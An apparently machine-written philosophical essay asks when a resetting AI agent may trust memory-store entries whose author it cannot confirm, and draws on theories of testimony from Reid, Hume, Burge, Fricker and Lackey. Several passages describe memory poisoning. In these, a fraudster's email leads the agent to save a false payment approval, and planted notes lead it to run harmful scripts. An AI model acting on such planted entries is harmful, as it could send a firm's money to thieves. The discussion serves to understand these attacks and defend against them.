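# When a resetting agent should trust memory entries of unverifiable provenance

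## What a resetting agent knows about its own notes

A resetting agent keeps no memory of its own between working sessions and relies on stored notes instead. Many AI agents now in use work this way. They run on large language models, programs that respond to the text they are currently given. When a session ends, that text is lost, along with everything the agent had worked out. To carry anything forward, the agent has to write it as an entry in a memory store, a set of files or a database that outlasts the session. At the start of the next session, the agent reads the entries and has to decide which to believe and which to act on, often with no way to confirm who wrote them or whether anyone has changed them since.

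The question of when it is rational to believe such an entry belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and justified belief. Philosophers studied similar questions, about trusting other people's word and one's own memory, long before machines kept notes.

### Starting from a file

Anthropic's developer guide *Using agent memory* describes one such system. Each session begins with a fresh context (the text the model can take into account), and the agent loses any state it has built up when the session ends. A developer can attach a memory store, which appears to the agent as a folder of text documents. The software adds a short description of the folder to the agent's instructions, and the agent reads and writes there with its usual file tools. In a related product, documented in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the agent is instructed to check its memory folder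 before doing anything else. It is also instructed to "assume interruption", since a reset could come at any moment and erase whatever it has not written down.

Trusting its own notes works well enough for an agent to keep a long project going. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes Claude playing Pokémon. Claude keeps tallies over thousands of game steps and maps the regions it has explored. After a reset, it reads its notes and continues training that has already taken hours. An agent that ignored those notes because it didn't know who wrote them would start the game again after every reset.

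Now take an agent that does programming and office work for a small firm. On Tuesday morning it opens its store and finds, among other things, these two entries:

- "The tests only pass when run from the root folder."
- "The client has approved payments to account X."

Suppose an agent finds two entries in its notes. According to one, the project's tests (automatic checks on its code) have to run from the root folder, which is the project's top folder. According to the other, the client has approved a payment. Both are short, plain sentences, and the agent doesn't remember writing either. If the entry about the tests is wrong, the agent wastes a few minutes, and it can find out by running the tests from somewhere else. If it acts on the payment entry, it could send money to a thief, and nothing in the folder will show whether the client approved anything.

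### What makes up provenance

An entry's provenance is who wrote it, where its content came from, and whether anyone later changed it. An agent can know one of these without knowing the others. It may also be unsure whether the writer was sincere and competent, which even a complete history of the file would not show.

An agent can't be sure it wrote an entry just because the entry is in its own folder. Developers can fill a store with material before any agent has run, and they can correct entries by hand afterwards. Several agents can also work in one store at the same time, as Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, sorts its files by author. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes the instruction files that people write from the notes that Claude writes for itself. But Claude's notes are plain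 text, and the user can edit or delete them at any time. The agent can learn from a note's location who was supposed to write it, which is some evidence about who did.

Later changes are harder to detect from inside a session, and the records of them are mostly for humans. In Anthropic's managed stores, every change saves a separate version, so a developer can look up which agent and session a memory came from, but the agent works from a folder holding the current text. Claude Code puts a "modified" time in a note's header when Claude writes the note. This helps the agent judge how old the information is, but it helps much less against tampering, because the time is in the same editable file as the note. With the memory tool, the text can also change on its way to the agent, because the developer's application carries out each file request and, as Anthropic tells developers, Claude reads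 whatever text the application returns.

Even if the agent wrote the entry about the tests and nobody has changed it since, the entry could still be wrong. An earlier session may have run the tests once from a subfolder, seen them fail because of a missing file, and drawn the wrong lesson. To know that "only" was true, the writer would have had to try several folders, and the reader can't tell from the entry whether it did.

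Designers of safer memory stores also have to distinguish who wrote an entry from where its content came from. In the *MemLineage* (2026) design, each entry has one field for its writer and another for a digital fingerprint of the original data it descends from. Other fields hold the earlier entries it was derived from, a trust level and the time of writing. A cryptographic signature covers the whole record. If the signature is valid and the signing key is secure, nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but the signature cannot show whether the writer understood the source.

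*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents' work can be traced, recommends that entries also record further details, including the supporting evidence, how it was turned into a note, and the history of updates. It distinguishes provenance that the surrounding software logs automatically from provenance that the agent merely declares, which it ranks as the weakest kind. If the payment entry also said "Confirmed with the client by phone," that would look like provenance, but anyone able to write the rest of the entry could have added it.

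Even a memory with perfect provenance can become outdated. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes how a memory can be accurate in every record and still mislead, because the reasons behind it later failed without the agent seeing it. The client may really have approved account X in March but closed it in May. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) advises developers to treat each retrieval of a memory as a risk decision, since a memory that was safe to store can go stale or be manipulated before it is used.

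### Writing down someone else's falsehood

It is tempting to go from "I wrote this" to "this originated with me". The inference fails, and the payment entry shows how.

On Monday the agent is sorting the firm's email and reads a message, apparently from the client, saying that payments to account X are approved. A fraudster sent it. The agent has a general instruction to save useful information, so it writes, "The client has approved payments to account X." The agent knew only that an email contained this claim, but its note doesn't mention the email. On Tuesday the email is no longer in its context. The entry is in the agent's own folder and usual phrasing, and a flawless log would correctly list the agent as its author, even though the content came from the fraudster.

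Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents build their memories from web pages, documents, emails and the output of other programs, then read them back as trusted knowledge, and that current systems have no robust way to track where those memories came from. Part of the trouble is that a model cannot reliably tell which source a claim came from when its context contains text from several. So the agent might have got the origin wrong even on Monday, with the email in front of it.

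Summarizing makes it even harder for an agent to tell where its notes came from. When a conversation grows too long, the software has the model compress it and continue from the summary, a step engineers call compaction. Anthropic describes how Claude Code keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs during compaction and discards redundant tool outputs. This helps the agent continue its work, but a discarded output may have been the only record of where a claim came from. According to Dash and colleagues, compaction instructions also typically don't include separating trusted from untrusted sources. An attacker can therefore poison the agent's memory, which means getting a false or harmful entry into its memory store, without having access to the store. It can be enough to put the falsehood where the agent will read it, because the agent may then save it to memory itself.

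The opposite inference, from "I didn't write this" to "I shouldn't believe it", is no better. Suppose the firm's bookkeeper typed in the payment entry while on the phone with the client. The agent didn't write that entry, but it is better founded than most of the agent's own notes.

### Reports, instructions and intentions

Both example entries are reports, which are true or false, so the agent can ask whether to believe them. Memory stores also contain instructions, such as "Send all payments to account X", and intentions, such as "Pay the March invoice on Friday" if the agent wrote it as a plan. These are neither true nor false. The agent needs to know whether an instruction came from someone with the authority to give it, and whether it still stands. For an intention, it needs to know whether the reasons for the plan still hold.

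Dash and colleagues similarly divide what an agent's long-term memory can hold into facts, records of past actions and their outcomes, and procedures, which are sets of steps that the agent loads and follows. Procedures are a more valuable target for an attacker because they directly govern what the agent does.

In practice, reports and instructions are often mixed. Anthropic suggests that users keep build commands, project conventions and "always do X" rules in the same file. A report can also have the effect of an instruction. If the agent's job is to pay invoices, it needs no further order once it believes that the client has approved the account. And most instructions depend on something being true. "Always run the tests from the root folder" is good advice only if the tests fail elsewhere, and "send all payments to account X" binds the agent only if someone entitled to decide this has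 decided it. So much of the worry about stored instructions is a worry about what to believe. The agent can ask what would have to be true for the instruction to bind it, and whether the entry gives it reason to believe that.

### Testimony and the right to believe it

Testimony, in the philosophers' sense, is someone's presenting something as true, in speech or writing, as a source of belief for others. It needs no courtroom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* counts every case in which one person tells another something. A stored report looks like testimony, with the peculiarity that the speaker may be the reader's own past self. (Remembering might seem to be the same thing, a message from one's past; Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, answers his title question with a no.)

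A belief is justified when the believer holds it on good enough grounds, which on a narrow reading are reasons she could cite. A detective is justified in thinking Smith guilty because Smith had a motive and left fingerprints on the weapon. Some philosophers think people can also have an entitlement, which is a right to believe something that does not depend on having evidence that its source is reliable. Most people who remember eating breakfast have never constructed an argument that their memory is reliable, yet it seems harsh to conclude that they have no right to believe they ate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* compares this with the right to vote, which citizens have without earning it and even if they don't know they have it.

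Fred Dretske and Tyler Burge, two philosophers who developed the idea, both hold that contrary evidence can take an entitlement away. A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. If the client calls and denies approving the payment, the agent has a reason to think the payment entry is false. If the agent instead learns that strangers can write to its store, it has no new evidence about the client, but it has lost much of its reason to rely on the entry. A defeater can itself be defeated. If the agent discovers that an unknown user edited the entry last week, it has a reason to doubt the entry, but that doubt mostly goes away if it then learns that the user is the firm's new bookkeeper.

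The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* opens with two cases that raise the question of how much a hearer needs before she may believe what she is told. In the first, a friend whom you know to be a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, and you believe her. In the second, you believe the same report from a stranger whom you have no reason to doubt and no particular reason to trust. Your belief is clearly justified in the first case, but much less clearly in the second.

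Reductionism, which goes back to David Hume, is the view that we may believe what we are told only if we have independent reason to trust the source. In the encyclopedia's formulation, that reason must not ultimately rest on more testimony. Anti-reductionism, which goes back to Thomas Reid, is the view that we may believe what we are told unless we have reason not to.

### Unconfirmed and suspect entries

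Reductionists and anti-reductionists agree that the agent should not simply believe an entry when it has a defeater, meaning a good, unanswered reason to suspect the entry. They disagree about entries whose origin is merely unconfirmed, which can easily be most of the entries in an ordinary store.

The payment entry is merely unconfirmed if it has no author line but looks like its neighbours and conflicts with nothing else the agent can see. It is suspect if the client's invoices all name a different account, or if the next line tells the agent not to mention account X to the client. The agent lacks proof of where the entry came from in both cases, but when the entry is suspect, the agent also has evidence that something is wrong.

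Missing provenance can be evidence against a memory entry, but only if the agent should have expected to find some. If the software signs every entry the agent writes, an unsigned entry in the agent's name is suspicious. A Claude Code note without a "modified" time is barely suspicious, if at all, because notes last written under older versions of the program don't have one.

General knowledge about risk is harder to classify. An agent may know that researchers have planted false entries in stores much like its own. That alone probably doesn't make everything in its store suspect, just as knowing that some people lie doesn't stop us from taking directions from strangers. But if the agent knows that it saves information from any email it receives, it knows something about the risk to its own store in particular. It can also see that a fraudster would want to plant an approved bank account,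 while hardly anyone gains from a false belief about which folder to run the tests from. So one entry may be suspect and another not, even if both are in the same file and lack an author line.

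## The case for trusting notes by default

Most entries in an ordinary store are neither confirmed nor suspect. An anti-reductionist thinks the agent may simply believe these, much as people believe a stranger who tells them the time. Philosophers have defended this default in several ways, and which notes it covers depends on which defence is right.

### Reid on honesty and trust

Thomas Reid wrote in 1764 that human nature contains two complementary dispositions. In the chapter reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he calls them the principle of veracity, which inclines people to say what they think, and the principle of credulity, which inclines them to believe what others say.

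Reid acknowledges that people lie, but he compares lying to taking medicine, which nobody does for its own sake. He argues that people lie when they want something they can't get otherwise, while telling the truth needs no motive, and that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie.

Reid's evidence for credulity is that small children believe nearly everything they are told and grow suspicious later. If people learned to trust others by checking what they heard, children would start out believing almost nothing, and their trust would grow with experience. Reid adds that most people couldn't find a reason for believing even a thousandth of what others tell them, so without this disposition to believe they would never learn enough to start reasoning for themselves.

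At the start of a session, a resetting agent is in a position a little like the child's. It has plenty of general knowledge, but it knows nothing about this firm and can't do its work without believing some of its notes. That shows that trust is useful, but not that the notes are true. In Reid's account, trust leads to true beliefs because people are mostly honest when nothing tempts them to lie. This supports trusting the entry about the tests quite well, since nobody had a reason to lie about it. It supports trusting the payment entry less, because money is a familiar temptation. Reid's account also may not apply to notes the agent wrote itself, because he was describing human nature, and we would have to find out whether a language model has a similar tendency to write true notes.

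### Coady on checking testimony

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued in a 1992 book that reductionists, who say people need independent grounds for thinking that testimony is generally reliable, ask for evidence nobody could collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a chain of informants. If I check what Alice said by asking Bill, and check Bill by asking Carly, I either come back to someone I have already asked or go on forever.

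People can check things for themselves, but nobody has checked very much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Coady's list of things most of us have never observed, which includes the geography of the world and a fair sample of our own country's laws. Coady also found several places in Hume's writings where Hume's supposed evidence for the reliability of testimony had come from other people.

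According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Van Cleve, a defender of reductionism, replies that he has checked thousands of statements himself. For example, people told him there was beer in the fridge, and he found it there. He thinks it doesn't matter that he has checked only a small share of what he believes, as long as the checks he made mostly came out right.

This is a good reply for a person, but a resetting agent forgets its checks. On Monday it confirms the entry by running the tests from a subfolder and seeing them fail. By Tuesday the only trace of that check is another entry, perhaps "Confirmed the note about the tests", and the agent can't confirm who wrote that one either. Van Cleve can remember his successful checks, but the agent has to look them up in the same store it is trying to assess. It can run the tests again in a few minutes. But confirming entries about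 folder names is poor evidence for entries about bank accounts, and to check the payment entry the agent would have to ask the client or the bookkeeper, which means relying on more testimony.

Coady's argument supports trust by default only if testimony does give people knowledge and there is no other way to explain how. Elizabeth Fricker, the best-known critic of the default, accepts the first condition but rejects the second, because she thinks a hearer only needs grounds for trusting this speaker on this occasion. Van Cleve is willing to give up the first condition for small children. He thinks it is practical for them to believe what adults say, but that they aren't justified in the sense that matters for knowledge. Many people will find that harder to accept about children than about a software agent, which might sensibly work from its notes without being justified in believing them.

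### Burge's Acceptance Principle

Tyler Burge's version of the default is broader than Reid's. Under his Acceptance Principle, from a 1993 paper, a person may accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. The hearer doesn't need evidence about the speaker or to have heard of the principle. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, quotes a later paper in which Burge explains that the stronger reasons must be available to the person, who doesn't have to rule out defeaters in advance.

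Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs Burge's reasoning roughly like this:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because making statements takes beliefs, intentions and the ability to use reasons.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because rational beings form beliefs through perception, memory and reasoning, which normally work.
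3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth, and someone who understands it may accept it if nothing counts against it.

The obvious objection is that rational beings lie, often for good reasons. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests. A liar may be doing what is best for himself, but his use of reason then conflicts with that function. Unless the hearer has a special reason to think the speaker is lying, he may presume that the speaker is not.

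The principle applies whether the source is, in Graham's examples, a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob. So the agent doesn't need to know whether an earlier session, a developer or another agent wrote the entry about the tests. Because the agent's right to believe the entry never depended on knowing the author, failing to confirm the author doesn't remove that right. Only some further fact would, such as a missing signature where there should be one.

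The principle also covers the payment entry, as long as the agent has no reason against accepting it, and may cover what the entry presupposes. Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, notes that Burge counts obvious presuppositions among the things a speaker presents as true. "Pay the March invoice into the client's approved account, X" is an instruction, but the writer presupposes that the client has approved account X. The agent could accept this by default as well, which is a lot to take from one line of unknown origin.

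However, an agent can be entitled to believe something false. If a fraudster's email led Monday's session to save the payment entry, then on Burge's view Tuesday's session is still entitled to believe it until it has some reason for doubt. Graham points out that, on this view, a hearer keeps the entitlement even among habitual liars, if he has no reason to think he is among them. By the same reasoning, an attacker could write an agent's entire store and the agent would still be entitled to believe it. A defender of Burge can rightly say that the agent has done nothing wrong, but the firm has still lost its money.

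Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason. One doubt is that a thing can rarely fulfil its function, as hardly any sperm fertilize eggs. Another is that people learn much of what they report by perception, which Burge himself came to think isn't necessarily reliable. Graham also distinguishes between reason's function of giving the reasoner true beliefs and its supposed function of passing them on to others. Telling someone something is an action, which people choose for their own purposes. This last doubt seems the most serious for stored notes. A fraudster's reason can work perfectly well, giving him the true beliefs about which account is his that he needs to carry out the fraud.

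Burge has since withdrawn some of his claims. According to Graham's *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (2018), Burge had decided by 2011 that justification from testimony always depends partly on experience, though he still held that the general reliability of testimony has a basis in reason.

Language models also cast doubt on the inference from intelligible text to a rational source. It is an open question whether a model has beliefs and reasons in the sense Burge needs. If it doesn't, a readable entry is a much weaker sign of a rational writer than a readable letter was in 1993. An anti-reductionist could then adopt something closer to Graham's position, on which the default holds because what people present as true is in fact mostly true in normal conditions. But someone would then have to find out whether the same is true of what models write in their notes.

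### A default that rests on social norms

In *How to Be an Anti-Reductionist*, Simion and Kelp (2020) agree that Burge hasn't dealt with lying. They keep a default as strong as his but base it on the bad social consequences of saying false things.

Simion and Kelp begin with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split, say, 100 euros, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single euro, but across many cultures proposers tend to offer around 40, and responders tend to refuse much lower offers. Graham took this to show that people absorb social norms and follow them even against their own interests. He thought they absorb a norm of telling the truth in the same way. Simion and Kelp object that responders stop following this pattern when enough money is at stake. In one experiment, only one of 24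 responders refused an offer at the highest stakes. If people drop their norms when a lot is at stake, those norms can't explain why anyone should believe a speaker who has a lot to gain by lying.

Their own explanation is that norms change people's interests. A liar risks punishment, disapproval and a damaged reputation, so telling the truth is normally rational, and people need an unusually strong reason to lie. Since speakers are honest by default, belief is the default for hearers, who don't need to know any of this. A child may cross the road on a green light because drivers do stop, even if she doesn't know why.

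If only the agent and the firm's staff can write to the store, the payment entry has this kind of backing, because a bookkeeper who invented an approval could lose her job. The agent's own notes are different because an earlier session has no job or reputation to lose. It usually has nothing to gain by lying either, and the greater danger is that it was careless. Simion and Kelp's norms forbid unsupported statements as well as lies, but they probably would not improve the agent's notes unless somebody reads them and corrects the agent.

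An outsider whom nobody can identify, such as the fraudster whose email ended up in the store, risks very little. Suppose the road in Simion and Kelp's example had no police and its cars had no number plates. Drivers might well not stop, and a green light wouldn't give the child any right to cross. Likewise, if untraceable people can get text into the store, directly or through the agent's email, the fact that was supposed to support the default may be missing.

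A defender could reply that norms of honesty govern testimony in general, even if a few speakers are untraceable. That seems right for the entry about the tests, which few outsiders would bother to invent. It is much less convincing for approvals of bank accounts, because untraceable outsiders have the most to gain from writing them.

The two accounts differ on an agent that doesn't know outsiders can write to its store. On Burge's view, it keeps its right to believe the payment entry until it learns something that counts against the entry. On Simion and Kelp's view, the right depends on what speakers actually do, so the agent may lack it without knowing. If they are correct, a developer who restricts who can write to the store helps prevent fraud and might also give the agent a right to believe its notes that it didn't have before.

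### Gullibility

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls a default right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She argues that anyone who can speak a language knows too much about how often people say false things to want to believe something just because someone said it.

One case critics use closely resembles an entry of unknown origin. Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher of testimony, imagines that aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and describes hungry tigers eating some of their friends. You have no evidence against this, but you don't know whether the notebook really is in English or whether the writer was serious, and Lackey thinks you shouldn't believe it. The agent is better placed because it knows what language its notes are in and what the folder is for. A reductionist will reasonably answer that these are positive reasons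 for trust, and that the agent is relying on them and not on any default.

Herbert discusses another example, Sanford Goldberg's Polyanna, who thinks the best of everyone. Today she has no reason to doubt what she hears, so on a simple version of the default she is entitled to believe it. But she would have believed it whatever reasons for doubt she had, and it seems wrong to say she gains knowledge this way.

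Goldberg and Henderson reply that the default belongs only to hearers who stay alert to defeaters, meaning they would notice a reason for doubt if there were one and respond to it. This alertness can be a background process that catches a new claim when it clashes with what the hearer already believes, so it doesn't require a deliberate check each time. If the invoices named account Y, for example, the agent would have to notice the clash with the payment entry. An agent that would pay account X regardless has no right to rely on the entry, even when X is the correct account.

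Fricker may feel that this gives her most of what she wanted, and Green suggests in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the remaining dispute could be largely about who gets to use the label "anti-reductionism". A worry from the other direction comes from Laurence BonJour, who argued about other kinds of beliefs that if evidence of unreliability can destroy a justification, then having no evidence of reliability should destroy it too. Green answers with the law of fraud. People who sue over a lie lose if they had reason to see through it, but not merely because they had no evidence that the liar was honest. Courts are deciding who should bear a loss, which isn't quite the same question, but the comparison does show that sensible people can hold the middle position.

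Alertness may not protect anyone. Simion and Kelp report psychological findings that people detect lies barely better than chance. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, concludes from such research that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. Herbert adds that where most people are honest, blind trust already produces mostly true beliefs, so it doesn't need monitoring to be reliable.

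All of this concerns people judging other people. An agent comparing an account number with an invoice has a different and probably easier task, but a competent forger will make the entry agree with everything else the agent is likely to look at. Staying alert is a decent answer to the charge that trusting by default is gullible, but it is much less effective at preventing fraud.

### Knowing that some entries are forgeries

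Suppose the agent learns that attackers have planted false entries in memory stores like its own, but it checks its notes and sees nothing wrong with them. May it still believe them by default?

Reid would say that an agent may trust its notes by default, at least while forgeries are rare. He thought lies leave the authority of testimony "only weakened", because there are comparatively few of them. On Burge's account, a hearer doesn't have to rule out defeaters in advance, and on Graham's reading of Burge, he may presume that conditions are normal until he has reason to think otherwise. Conditions are still fairly normal when there are a few forgers, just as they are when there are a few liars. If the mere possibility of forgery defeated every entry, the mere possibility of lying would defeat all testimony, and no one could trust testimony by default.

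An entry can lose the default even when nothing about it looks wrong, so it isn't enough for the agent to check for odd phrasing or a clash with the invoices and believe whatever passes. Two of Simion and Kelp's examples show why. In one, a doctor tells you that your tumour is benign while sweating, babbling and looking away, and these visible signs defeat the default. In the other, a used-car salesman tells you that a car is in mint condition. Your general knowledge about used-car salesmen defeats the default here, even if this one shows no sign of lying.

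The same thing happens with money. A shopkeeper knows that some counterfeits are in circulation, but she accepts her customers' bills without checking them. Then the police tell her that half the twenties in town this week are fakes, good enough to pass at a counter. She can go on accepting fives, but she would be foolish to accept another twenty unchecked, even if it looks normal, because looking normal is reassuring only if counterfeits usually have a visible flaw.

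So general knowledge about forgery can defeat the default for a whole class of entries without affecting the rest of the store. Whether it does depends on how common forgeries are in that class and whether a forgery could be detected. None of these philosophers says how common is too common, which is a question for probability theory. Forged approvals of bank accounts are probably more common than forged notes about folders, because fraudsters have more to gain from them, and they can read exactly like real ones. The agent therefore has good reason not to take the payment entry on trust, however ordinary it looks. It can still believe the entry about the tests, and would soon find out if that entry were false.

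One problem is that the agent has to guess what attackers want. An attacker who expects scrutiny of payments may instead plant something dull, such as a false note about which script starts the tests, so that the agent runs a harmful program. The agent should sort entries by what somebody could gain if it acted on them, rather than by how suspicious their subject sounds. Even that won't help if the agent learns that an outsider has been able to rewrite the whole store, because it then has a reason to doubt every entry.

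An agent that can no longer trust an entry by default can still find reasons to believe it, but those reasons must bear on that particular entry. Simion and Kelp make this point about a murder suspect who is generally truthful. His record of honesty is weak evidence because he has an excellent reason to lie on this occasion. Similarly, fifty correct entries about folders and build commands give the agent very little reason to believe the payment entry. Calling the client on a number the firm had before the email arrived would give it a much stronger reason.

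## The case for making notes earn trust

A reductionist wants reasons like that phone call before trusting either the payment entry or the entry about the tests, even when nothing looks wrong. This demand is less severe than it sounds, because most reasons take less effort to get than a phone call, and the better reductionists think ordinary hearers already have plenty of them.

### Hume on witnesses

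Hume argues in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we learn to trust testimony the same way we learn about cause and effect. We can't tell just by inspecting smoke that there must be a fire. We connect the two because we have so often found them together. Likewise, we can't tell from a sentence about the weather alone whether it is true, so our confidence in it has to come from having found that reports usually match the facts. Hume grants that people are inclined to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying, but he thinks we learned this from experience too, and that without that experience we wouldn't trust testimony at all.

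If trust comes from experience, it should vary with experience. For Hume, a hundred cases in favour and fifty against leave us in doubt, while a hundred to one make us fairly sure. We should judge each report by the record of reports of that kind. He also lists warning signs, such as witnesses who contradict each other, have something to gain, or insist too hard. Unusual claims need more support. Hume defends an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost, because nothing in the prince's experience of a hot country resembled it.

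Hume and Reid would probably worry about the same entries, since both know that money tempts people. They differ more over an agent that is new to the firm. Reid would let it trust at first and learn caution later, while Hume would want it to base its trust on a track record, which it doesn't have for this client or this bookkeeper.

### One speaker at a time

Philosophers have read Hume as a global reductionist, someone who thinks a hearer first needs evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Coady objects that nobody could collect this evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection, that the evidence wouldn't be much use because testimony is too mixed. Your friends are probably very reliable about which music they like and less so about politics, so you learn little about either from an average over both. Similarly, most entries in a memory store may be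 correct because most are about folders, which is little help in judging an entry about something else.

Local reductionism asks only for reasons to trust this speaker, about this subject, on this occasion. Fricker, its best-known defender, agrees that the global project is hopeless but denies that anyone needs to carry it out. A speaker's general reliability doesn't settle whether to believe a particular statement, because someone who is wrong about most things can still be right about what she had for breakfast, and a generally reliable person can be a poor witness where her emotions are involved or where someone has misled her.

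Fricker also tries to specify what the hearer needs to know. As a first approximation, a speaker is trustworthy about a claim on an occasion if, were she to assert it then, it would be true. Requiring only that she isn't in fact asserting something false would be too weak, because anyone who already knew the claim was true would know that much without knowing anything about her. For example, an agent that already has the client's signed approval of account X knows that the payment entry is true, but it has learned nothing about whether the entry's writer is trustworthy, and the entry adds nothing to what it already knew.

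Fricker keeps the evidence a hearer has about a claim from other sources separate from the evidence the telling adds, given what he knows about the teller. This separation is also useful for an agent reading its memory. If the March invoice names account X, the invoice is evidence about the account, and it would be equally good evidence if the memory store were empty. The agent shouldn't infer from the invoice that a memory entry naming X came from a careful writer, and then count that entry as a second confirmation.

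One difficulty is that the agent may not know who wrote an entry. Critics of local reductionism raise a similar problem about a traveller who arrives in a new country and asks a stranger in the street for directions to her hotel. She seems justified in believing the answer, although she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Kenyon, who defends local reductionism, replies that a hearer can draw on other information about the context. For instance, people in the street often know the area and rarely gain anything by misdirecting a tourist. If this reply works for the traveller, it should also work for the agent, which may know a good deal about the situation in which an entry was written.

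### What would explain the entry

Peter Lipton meets the demand for reasons differently. In *The Epistemology of Testimony* (1998), he accepts that we can't justify everything we've been told using only premises that don't depend on testimony. He thinks it more promising to show that we assess testimony by the same rules of inference as everything else. Counting how often reports matched the facts is too narrow a rule. Scientists believe in things nobody can see because those things would best explain the data, and Lipton suggests that hearers do something similar. *Alien Abduction* (2007) proposes that we believe what we are told when its truth would be part of the best explanation of why we were told it.

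This needn't involve much deliberation. Lipton borrows Fricker's example of buying a rail ticket to Sheffield. If the clerk says it costs thirty-six pounds, you believe her, but you wouldn't have believed thirty-six pence or thirty-six thousand pounds. In Lipton's picture, we often accept what we're told by default until something triggers us to work out why the speaker said it.

Gilbert Harman divided the hearer's reasoning into two steps, in a passage that opens the testimony chapter of the textbook *Inferring and Explaining*. The hearer first infers that the speaker made a claim because he believed it, not because he had something to gain or muddled his words. The hearer then infers that the speaker believed it because he witnessed it, not because he misremembered or hallucinated it.

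Harman's steps distinguish the two example entries fairly well. An earlier session probably wrote that the tests only pass from the root folder because it believed this, and probably believed it because it had seen the tests pass there and fail somewhere else. If this explanation is right, most of the entry is true, but the word "only" is less well supported because the session may have seen just one failed run.

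With the payment entry, the first step can succeed while the second fails, because the writer may have sincerely believed a fraudster's email. That would explain the entry as well as a real approval would, so the agent needs other evidence, such as how clients normally tell the firm about a new account. Lipton's proposal is a good guide to where to look, but it is less helpful about how much better one explanation must be before the agent may believe it.

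### The alien's diary

The alien notebook from the argument about gullibility is the best-known case for requiring reasons to trust testimony. *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* (Perrine, 2014) quotes Lackey's fullest version of it.

Sam is walking through a forest when he sees someone in the distance drop a book. Her appearance tells him she is an alien, but he knows nothing about her kind or her planet. He loses sight of her and picks up the book, which appears to be in English and looks like a diary. On the first page he reads that some of the author's people were eaten by tigers while exploring Earth, and he believes it. The book is in fact a diary written in English, and its author is reliable and was telling the truth.

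Lackey thinks it is plainly irrational for Sam to believe the alien's diary. Deceiving others may be normal where the alien comes from. Her language may be "Twenglish", which looks exactly like English but uses the sign for "not" to affirm things. The apparent diary may be what we would call science fiction. In *on testimony*, an interview by Marshall, Lackey says that for all Sam knows, each of these possibilities is as likely as the straightforward reading. Sam has no evidence against the diary, so anti-reductionism seems to imply that he may believe it. Lackey concludes that anti-reductionism is wrong.

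She also has a spoken version. Malagutti (2023), in *An a priori Shift in Non-Reductionist Accounts of Testimony*, considers it stronger because it avoids distractions about diaries. An alien tells a man called George, in what sounds like English, that it had oranges for breakfast. Fricker would trust nearly anybody about what they had for breakfast, but that trust depends on knowing a lot about people, and George has no such knowledge of aliens.

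Lackey isn't a reductionist, though, because she doesn't think good reasons are enough. Suppose you have excellent grounds for trusting Beth, and she tells you that Carl is an authority on wild birds. Carl then tells you, correctly, that albatrosses have a larger wingspan than any other wild bird. But Beth has made a rare mistake about Carl. He is incompetent and insincere, and he believes this through wishful thinking. Lackey says you aren't justified in believing him, however good your reasons were.

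On her intermediate view, justification depends on both the hearer and the speaker. The hearer needs positive reasons for accepting the report, no undefeated defeaters, and a working ability to take in what people tell him. The testimony has to be reliable, and the surroundings have to be suitable for receiving reliable reports. Because the speaker's reliability contributes to the justification, the hearer's reasons can be weaker than a reductionist would require. They need only be good enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational.

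An agent could easily be in the position of someone listening to Carl. Its instructions, written by a careful developer it has good reason to trust, describe the memory store as a record of checked facts. But during one session, an agent guessed that the tests only pass from the root folder and wrote this down without running anything. The guess happened to be right. According to Lackey, the agent that reads this entry has done everything required of it and still lacks a justified belief. That seems right as a judgement about the belief, but it doesn't help the agent decide which entries to trust, because a lucky guess and a checked fact look the same in the file.

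### Does Sam have a reason for doubt?

Some anti-reductionists disagree with Lackey about the case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can say that Sam may take the diary at face value, and that being too suspicious of others' reports is also a vice. Green adds a comparison with eyesight, in which someone is suddenly transported somewhere unfamiliar and seems to see objects through a window. They have no evidence that the window isn't a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. If they may believe their eyes without such evidence, it's not clear why Sam needs evidence before believing the diary.

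Perrine accepts that Sam doesn't know about the tigers, and explains this without giving up the default. As an adult, Sam knows many ways testimony can go wrong. He can dismiss most of them with human writers because he knows they are rare, but he knows he has never dealt with an alien before. So he ought to have doubts, and those doubts are a defeater. Perrine tests this by changing the case. If Sam finds the diary in the forest and never sees the alien, he may believe an ordinary-looking account of tigers attacking an expedition in Asia. A four-year-old who does see the alien may also believe the diary, because he hasn't yet learned how testimony goes wrong.

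Malagutti objects that Perrine applies what Sam has learned about the failures of testimony to aliens, but applies what Sam has learned about its successes only to humans. Malagutti sees no justification for the difference. I don't think the objection succeeds.

A danger can persist in new surroundings where the old reasons for dismissing it no longer hold. For example, someone who learned to pick mushrooms at home and then moves abroad should still expect some to be deadly, but she can no longer rely on her knowledge of which ones are safe.

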